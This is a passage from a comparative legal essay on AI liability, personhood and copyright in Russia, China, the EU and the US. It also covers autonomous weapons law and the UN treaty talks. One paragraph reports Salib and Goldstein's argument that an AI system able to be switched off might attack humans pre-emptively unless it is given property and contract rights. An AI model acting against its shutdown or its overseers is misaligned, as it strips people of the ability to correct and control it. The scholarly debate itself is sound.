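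Observers disagree about how strictly China regulates AI. The companion measures look severe because they closed popular services almost overnight. But the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Chinese regulators are gentler with AI companies than their rules suggest, because the government wants the industry to grow. Both views could be right if officials act quickly on user dependence and political content but are more patient about copyright or mistakes. Companies can judge their risk by what the regulator has punished, but that record is little help to a victim whose harm the regulator tolerates.

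## How European and American law differ

Sukhanov wrote that the March 2026 draft contradicted all modern legal systems. The European Union and the United States agree that an AI system is not a legal subject, but they compensate people harmed by one differently. The result can also depend on the EU country or US state where the victim sues.

### The electronic person in the European Parliament

The 2017 resolution that Guo cites as a precedent was cautious. The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six options for compensating people harmed by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a public register linking each robot to a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into such a fund. The last option was to make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "in the long run". Parliament also stated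 in the resolution that, for the present, a human and not a robot must be responsible.

The limited-liability option would have protected manufacturers without creating a new legal person. Sukhanov suspects that Russian developers want the same protection. Victims can lose out under either arrangement, so the size of the compensation fund matters more than the robot's legal status.

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report in *AI as Legal Persons* that 156 experts from 14 countries signed a letter against the proposal, and that the Commission's own expert group also rejected it. The European Parliament dropped the idea in its 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, adopted by 626 votes to 25. It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can make those people pay. Because this argument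 does not depend on what machines lack, better models would weaken it only if AI systems started to build and deploy one another. Some Europeans disagreed with Parliament, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020).

### American bans on AI personhood

Some American states have gone further and forbidden AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids every governmental entity, which would include a court, from granting or recognising personhood for AI, weather, plants or bodies of water. Liebman sees both laws mainly as a backlash against campaigns for the rights of animals and nature.

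Counts of such laws vary because the states have taken different approaches. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban from the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". Tennessee also chose a definition. Since April 2026, "person" in its code has excluded AI, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House passed a ban 94 to 2, but it apparently never became law.

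The sponsors' reasons are partly religious and partly financial. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes its aim as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator wants to establish that AI is not a person and that people cannot use it to avoid criminal liability.

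A ban on personhood does little to defeat that defence. A company whose robot injures someone in Idaho can argue, without calling the robot a person, that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did. California limits the defence directly. Under a statute in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

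The bans on AI personhood also do not affect companies. Novelli and colleagues mention a proposal by Shawn Bayern and others to write a company's operating agreement so that an AI system's decisions count as the company's acts. The company would be the legal person, and its creditors could normally claim only what it owned. Idaho's ban would not obviously prevent this.

### What legal status would be for

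American legal scholars have written about AI personhood since the 1980s. In a 1992 essay now widely regarded as foundational, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. According to Novelli and colleagues, he saw two obstacles. A trustee must answer for negligence, and must use judgment when something unplanned happens. Solum used the example to test theories and did not settle whether AI should be a person. Today's systems handle unplanned situations far better than those of 1992, so answering for negligence is now the harder problem.

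In 2024 Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein gave a newer reason for granting AI systems legal rights, which is to protect humans. They would let advanced systems own property, make contracts and bring some claims for wrongful harm. They argue that a system has a motive to attack first if its goals conflict with ours and we can switch it off at will. If it can trade and keep what it earns, it has something to lose from conflict.

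This argument differs from most of the Russian and Chinese proposals, which aim to pay victims or simplify commerce. It depends on the AI expecting courts to enforce its rights against the people who run it, and on humans remaining useful trading partners. If an AI could take whatever it wanted, contracts would give it little reason for restraint. The argument therefore best suits a period when neither humans nor AI could easily overpower the other.

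The main objection, made by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors in 2017, is that legal personality for AI would let manufacturers use their machines to avoid liability. Simon Chesterman thinks supporters overstate the gaps in liability that personality is meant to fill. Novelli and colleagues add that limited liability is justified for companies because it encourages people to invest together, a reason that applies less well to AI systems. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) proposes a limited, context-dependent recognition of AI that leaves ultimate liability with humans. This is much like Filipova and Koroteev's electronic agent, and it too does little to help victims get compensation.

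### Authors without minds, promises without intent

The leading American case on machine authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), began when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

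The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. An author owns the copyright at once, so the author must normally be able to own property. The term of protection depends on the author's death, and heirs may inherit certain rights. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, but "machines lack minds and do not intend anything". The court conceded that none of these points is decisive alone, since nineteenth-century married women wrote protected books that the law forbade them to own. It held only that the statute as a whole assumes a human author.

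The court did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had raised that argument too late. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since applicants can simply name the person who used the AI. That person still has to show a human contribution. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register a picture whose maker had used at least 624 prompts, and in January 2025 it concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output.

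Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, copyright also requires a human's free and creative choices. In 1988, by contrast, the British Parliament defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements for creating it. Chinese and Russian courts have had no such provision to apply.

American law does not require a machine to have intentions in order to make a contract. Nearly all the states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can make a contract that no human has reviewed. Like China's rule for online shops, the act binds the people who use the programs.

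The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistaken statement comes from Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, although another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

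Air Canada's argument was a small example of what Bryson and her co-authors had feared, although Canadian law gave the chatbot no legal status that could shield the airline from liability. The result is compatible with the Hangzhou court's refusal to enforce a chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan, because Moffatt had good reason to believe what an airline's own service told him about its fares, and he proved a loss. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would also fit a shop's sales bot in most countries.

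### Europe's new rules on defective software

In the 2020 resolution, Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with joint liability where there was more than one operator. But the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have kept the fault rule and made claims easier to prove, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems instead. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert blames the withdrawal on disagreement among member states and resistance from industry.

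Fault therefore remains a matter for national law. A German victim normally has to prove fault, while a French victim may be able to use a rule that makes whoever controls a thing liable without fault, if a court accepts that software is a thing. The contrast between Russia and China has a rough counterpart inside the EU.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces its old rules on defective products and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it online. A victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove fault. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the defect. The court may also presume it when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

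A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if software still under its control caused the defect. This could help the neighbour whose hedge a robot mower cuts down after learning the wrong route. In China, the manufacturer could argue that the mower had no defect when it left the factory.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, injury to reputation or damage to property used only for business. Liang, whose case involved a nonexistent campus, the lawyer Li and the grower whose roses froze would all have to rely on national law. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

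### American tort law and the bills to change it

In the United States, compensation for wrongful harm is mainly a matter of state law. The victim usually has to prove negligence. Courts also hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but many decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

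Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a mother's claims against the makers of Character.AI, a companion app that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

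The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would set national product liability standards for AI systems. Stone explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system may have to pay the victim instead, as Leake & Andersson describe in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

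The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk advocacy group, has drafted a stricter model bill for the states. Developers of the most advanced models would pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim could not prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. They would be liable even when a model did something they neither intended nor could have prevented. By contrast, a bill considered by Illinois legislators, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would spare a developer liability for such harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the bill's requirements by accepting the EU's safety rules, so a European regulation could help protect an American company from liability under Illinois law.

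### Four systems compared

| | Russia | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI be a legal subject? | No | No | No | No, and Idaho and Utah forbid it |
| Default liability rule | Fault, which the defendant must disprove | Fault, which the victim must prove | National law, mostly fault | State law, mostly negligence, which the victim must prove |
| Is a chatbot a product? | Usually a service, but consumers can claim for defective services without proving fault | No, a service | The software is; information is not | Unsettled |
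| Who is an author? | A human who contributed creative labour | The user, if prompts and choices show enough effort | A human who made creative choices | A human; prompts alone are not enough for the Copyright Office |
| Who is answerable to the state? | Mainly developers of sovereign and national models | Mainly the provider | Providers and professional users | Companies, mostly under state laws |

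The row on products matters most to victims, because the rules there often determine whether they must prove fault. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take ten times the right dose of a medicine, he ends up in hospital, and the company can show that it tested the system carefully. In China he would probably get no compensation. In Russia he could probably claim as a consumer of a defective service. In the United States the result would depend on the state, the judge and perhaps the jury.

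In the EU, liability would depend on whether the chatbot's answer counts as faulty software or as information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company would compare itself to the newspaper. The patient could reply that a chatbot is a program whose function is to produce answers, and that this function failed. His argument seems better, since otherwise the directive would cover chatbots but exclude the main way they injure people. No court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

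Russia's rule on default liability is the most favourable to claimants in the table, but American procedure narrows the gap. Before trial, an American claimant can demand the company's internal documents and question its engineers under oath. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, and juries can award large sums. A Russian claimant benefits from the presumption of fault, but when the company tries to rebut it, she has fewer ways to find out what the company knew.

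Companies answer to the state in different ways. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The maximum fine for a Chinese companion app is 200,000 yuan, though officials can also order it to suspend its service. In the United States, a state's attorney general typically has to sue. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that under a New York law effective in January 2027, such a suit could lead to damages, the closure of a companion chatbot or the destruction of its data. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer laws. California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

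Some American scholars think lawsuits after harm occurs are not enough. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls relying on them alone inadequate and partly perverse, because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the dangers. Congress has not yet passed a general statute on the most advanced AI models, although members of both parties have drafted one.

The legal systems differ only in degree on who counts as a legal subject or an author. None accepts a machine as either, and the bans in Idaho and Utah mostly put into words a rule that already applied. The systems vary in how much human work they require for copyright. The Beijing court protected Li's portrait because of his prompts, settings and choices, but the US Copyright Office would probably refuse to register it. Lin edited his half-heart balloon by hand, so he might have been able to register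 his own changes there.

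## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility of states

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and the Russian AI law allows special rules for defence. When an army's machine kills someone abroad, the main rules come from the international law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that Russia and China have joined but the United States has not.

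Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose an army launches a drone that circles over a road and dives at the first tank it recognises. Its software mistakes a school bus for a tank, and twenty children die. The operator who launched the drone never saw the bus, her commander had approved the flight that morning, and the manufacturer is in another country.

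### Operator, commander, manufacturer, state

A war crime normally requires intent. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, it is a grave breach to wilfully make civilians the object of attack, or to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. The operator meant to hit tanks, but a court might still convict her if she launched the drone over a busy road knowing that the software often confused buses with tanks, because international judges have sometimes treated recklessness as wilful. If she was merely careless, she may face military discipline but probably not a war-crimes trial.

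The commander is a more natural target for prosecutors. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if his subordinates commit crimes, he knew or had information that should have told him, and he did not do what he could to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine does not cover a drone's actions, because a drone cannot commit a crime. Lawmakers could in theory fill this gap by treating the drone as an electronic person and a kind of soldier. In 2019, however, the states that discuss these weapons at the UN, including Russia and China, accepted eleven guiding principles, among them that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that policymakers should not describe such weapons as if they were human.

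Command responsibility still applies when soldiers misuse autonomous weapons. If a crew keeps releasing drones over a crowded market and their colonel ignores the reports, he is as liable as if they were firing mortars. In the case of the bus, prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision. Article 57 of the Protocol obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it turns out not to be. The duty to call it off has little effect unless somebody can still see the target and stop the weapon.

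Russia, China and the United States are not members of the International Criminal Court. Unless an autonomous weapon's strike took place in a country that accepts the court's jurisdiction, a trial would probably depend on the attacking army's prosecutors.

Claims against manufacturers have rarely succeeded. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that built the ship's weapons system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because American law bars such suits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

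In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed a set of articles on state responsibility. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because an army is part of the state, and under Article 7 the state answers for its soldiers even when they exceed their orders. Launching a drone is therefore the state's act, whether or not the drone has a will.

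Breach is harder to establish, because the Protocol mostly requires armies to take care. If the army tested the drone thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the mistake, it may have broken no rule and owe the victims nothing. The grower whose roses froze would likewise get nothing under a fault rule if nobody was at fault.

States have accepted stricter liability for other machines. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which binds both Russia and China, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. After the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Moscow paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The American jurist Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even where nobody had committed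 a war crime. Victims' families might still receive no compensation, because claims of this kind belong to governments, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that a state's courts generally cannot hear suits over what another state's army did in war.

Chinese and Russian jurists who write about such weapons also hold people responsible. Li Qiang and Xie Dan (2019), in *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, argue that existing law applies to AI weapons and that humans must answer for breaches. In Russia, Andrei Neznamov and Viktor Naumov, whose early work on robots with Arkhipov helped to start the Russian debate, published a model convention on robotics in 2017 that included rules on military robots. It can still be unclear which person is responsible. The engineer who chose the pictures used to train the software to recognise tanks may have done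 more to cause the strike than the officer who picked the road.

### China's five features

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. In 2016 China suggested a similar binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

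In a paper for the expert group in April 2018, China gave the weapons it had in mind five features:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and extending its abilities beyond what humans expected.

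A 2022 paper used the same list to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it said states should ban. It proposed that states regulate but not ban "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time and armies can use them in line with the law of war.

Critics object that the definition bans almost nothing, because a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, and one with an off switch would escape the ban. Article 51 of the Protocol already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that kills regardless of target is unlawful anyway. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that changed unpredictably. In 2018, Chinese delegates said that they would ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. The American analyst Elsa Kania, in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal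 Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), suspected that China wanted to keep its options open. She pointed out that the Chinese air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the delegates' statement.

The fifth feature also fits the technology badly. Developers normally finish training a model before they release it, so a drone can act in ways nobody expected without learning in flight.

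China could reply that narrow bans sometimes work. A Chinese company was marketing a portable blinding laser, the ZM-87, when states adopted the laser protocol, and later stopped making it. But that protocol applied to a weapon already on sale, and it is hard to name any weapon, on sale or in development, that has all five features on China's list.

The drone over the road shows a more practical problem. If the enemy jams its radio link, nobody can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable". But it hunts specifically for tanks and does not evolve, so it is not "unacceptable" either. China's scheme seems to have no category for it, although jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous and this is the kind of autonomous weapon that armies at war most want.

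### Russia's case against a new treaty

Russia was blunter in explaining its vote against a 2023 resolution, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Its representative said that international law fully applies to these weapons and does not need to be adapted, and he opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium. He also argued that autonomous weapons can be more effective than a human operator and can reduce errors.

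Russian diplomats accept human control in principle. In their papers to the expert group, they call it necessary but leave its forms and methods to each state. They dismiss the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other governments prefer, as more political than legal. They place responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. This matches the view of most Russian civil lawyers that AI is an object.

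One Russian paper adds that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. If that system is itself a computer, one machine would be supervising another, and the human control that Russia accepts could be minimal. Because each state chooses the form of control, no other state could object.

Few dispute that existing law applies. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted separately in 2023 on a paragraph affirming it, only India voted against. The disagreement is over whether that law is specific enough. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most of the governments that met in Geneva in November 2026 thought that the laws of war had not been designed with automated targeting in mind. In the bus case, the commander had to take "feasible" precautions, but no treaty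 settles how often the software may mistake a bus for a tank in tests, how long the drone may circle, or how large an area it may search. An army judges for itself whether it has done enough to launch a drone, whereas a public chatbot in China has to meet a numerical pass mark before its launch.

Russia's point about errors deserves a better answer than it usually gets. If the software confused buses with tanks less often than tired soldiers did, requiring a human to approve every strike could lead to more civilian deaths. But nobody can know whether the software is more accurate without agreed tests, so the argument is a better reason to adopt common technical standards than to go without them.

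### Human judgment and human control

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment by choosing the place, time and type of weapon, and the directive does not require anyone to approve each strike.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began using it in 2013. The European Parliament adopted it in 2018, when it called for a ban on weapons that select and attack individual targets without such control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has given the most concrete account of what it could require. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose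 effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and requiring that humans be able to supervise and intervene.

France and Germany have favoured a two-level scheme that would ban weapons operating wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the others. China's scheme has a similar structure, but its ban covers only weapons that are also unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-evolving.

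| Formula | Would it rule out the drone over the road? |
|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment (United States) | Probably not, if the army tested it and a commander chose the place and time |
| Limits and supervision (ICRC) | Yes, if it can roam widely for hours with no link; perhaps not, if it searches a short stretch of road for ten minutes while someone watches |
| Five features (China) | No |
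| Control in a form each state chooses (Russia) | Only if the state using it decided so |

American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" partly because a person can fully control a weapon and still use it disastrously. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their equipment, but they had complete control over the missiles that destroyed the airliner, so requiring human control would not have saved anyone on board.

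Control matters more for determining who is responsible. If someone had to look at the bus before the drone dived, investigators could ask what she saw and how long she had to decide. If the last human decision was to launch the drone that morning, they can only ask whether the launch was reasonable, and an officer can usually give a plausible answer. The American formula therefore lets an army spread the decision among the people who wrote the requirements, tested the software and approved the mission, each of whom may have done an adequate job.

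### The votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on an Austrian-led resolution about autonomous weapons. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | For |
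| December 2024, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | Abstained | For |
| December 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Every member state has a vote in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee took up autonomous weapons again on 29 October 2026, when 163 countries voted in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

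The early resolutions asked for little. The 2023 text requested a report from the Secretary-General on the views of member states. In 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international criminal law applies and that armies must not use a weapon that they cannot use lawfully (United Nations, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the states that abstained included China, India and Israel. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained, presumably because they did not want to give up a technology that might help them against Russia.

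In December 2025 the Assembly went further and urged the parties to the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had previously supported the resolution, opposed it. The new wording may have contributed to this change, but a change of government in Washington probably explains more of it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the United States also voted that day against resolutions on military AI and on an arms race in space.

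Russia seems to want new weapons treaties where it fears an American lead and to oppose them where it relies on the weapons itself, and other powers may reason in the same way. In 2024 it cast the only vote against resolutions supporting the treaties on land mines and on cluster munitions. But Russia and China have promoted their own treaty against weapons in space since 2008, so Russia's votes do not follow from a general belief that existing law is enough.

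China's abstentions are harder to interpret. It proposed a binding protocol in 2016, so it might have been expected to vote for talks about one. By abstaining, it avoids endorsing a process likely to produce a wider definition of autonomous weapons than its own, and it leaves the opposition to others. In December 2025, Russia and the United States were among the five states that voted against the resolution on military AI and the nine that voted against one demanding human control over nuclear command systems. China voted against neither, and it had already agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

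### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked its expert group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

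On 5 September 2026 the group, with 128 countries, agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, and campaigners complained that leading powers were stalling.

The parties then had to decide at their review conference, from 16 November, whether to turn those elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

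The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a protocol was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the plan became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols. Supporters of a treaty then accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a protocol.

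At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the result a softened agreement.

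That last description seems the fairest. The 2023 mandate had already allowed the group to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one adds a deadline and the instrument itself. But the states that resisted gave up little, because Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding protocol in 2028. Løvold and Jurist both name these two countries as the main obstacles, and neither mentions China. China may not have needed to object, since the final text commits it to nothing broader than its own five features.

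Governments that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as they did with land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would bind the army that hit the bus only if its government had joined.

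## How legal differences could affect agreements on advanced AI

Pessimists hold that governments fail to agree about AI because of power and secrecy, whatever their jurists think. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons fit this view, since the diplomats who removed "negotiate" from the text were not arguing about whether a drone is a legal subject. Optimists reply that Russia, China, the European Union and the United States all refuse to treat an AI system as a legal subject, so every duty in a treaty would fall on a human, a company or a state. Existing agreements give some support to both views.

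### What governments have agreed so far

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has come closest to addressing the legal question. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template that parliaments can copy, not a treaty. It covers contracts that use AI or smart contracts, and deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a program's actions to a person. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose. UNCITRAL added that an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution.

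Under that rule, the bookshop whose agent ordered 4,000 yuan of printer paper would be the buyer, and nobody would have to decide the agent's legal status. The words "for that purpose" would probably also protect the company that Liang sued from liability, because it had not deployed its chatbot to make promises.

The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote on 4 December 2024. The Russian research centre ICLRC, whose experts took part in the work, expects national legislatures to use the model law as a reference point. The model law is the optimists' best evidence, but governments gave up little. Parliaments can ignore it, and Article 7 does not change national rules on the consequences of attribution, such as damages.

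In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The treaty obliges governments to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. One of the main disagreements was whether to bind private companies. American negotiators, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted flexibility. The Europeans accepted a looser text because they wanted many countries to join and the AI Act would bind EU members anyway. The treaty exempts most private-sector activity and the use of AI for national security.

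China took no part in the talks. Russia could not join them as a member, because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Hoxtell reports that American officials also saw the treaty as a tool in their contest with rivals such as China. Because the talks left out both countries, the treaty cannot show whether their legal doctrine would have been an obstacle to agreement.

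China has since created a forum of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more states signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Georgia had also signed the Council of Europe's treaty. The list of 37 signatories in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Brazil and South Africa but not the United States or any EU country.

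Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Chinese legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

The Greek jurist Magliveras (2026) examines the agreement article by article. The organisation's functions include training, matching suppliers with buyers, and coordinating technical standards and governance rules, but only for civilian AI. None of them concerns compensation or inspection. The members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With only three members, China and one partner could outvote the third. Magliveras worries that a single vote could be enough for a decision, but if only two members voted, both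 would have to agree.

The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts that gives advice and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can talk. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras complains that neither can produce binding rules.

| Instrument | Russia | China | United States | Who answers for what AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL model law | Free to copy it | Free to copy it | Free to copy it | The person who uses the system |
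| Council of Europe treaty | Outside | Outside | Signed in 2024 | Governments, chiefly for public bodies |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Outside | Joined | Joined | The humans who decide on nuclear use |
| UN panel and dialogue | Member state | Member state | Member state | No rule |
| WAICO agreement | Signed | Ratified | Outside | No rule on liability; civilian AI only |

### A ban on AI personhood

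Russia, China and the EU would give up almost nothing by promising never to treat AI systems as legal persons. American negotiators would have to consider the individual states, because state law usually decides who or what counts as a legal person, but Idaho and Utah already bar AI systems from that status.

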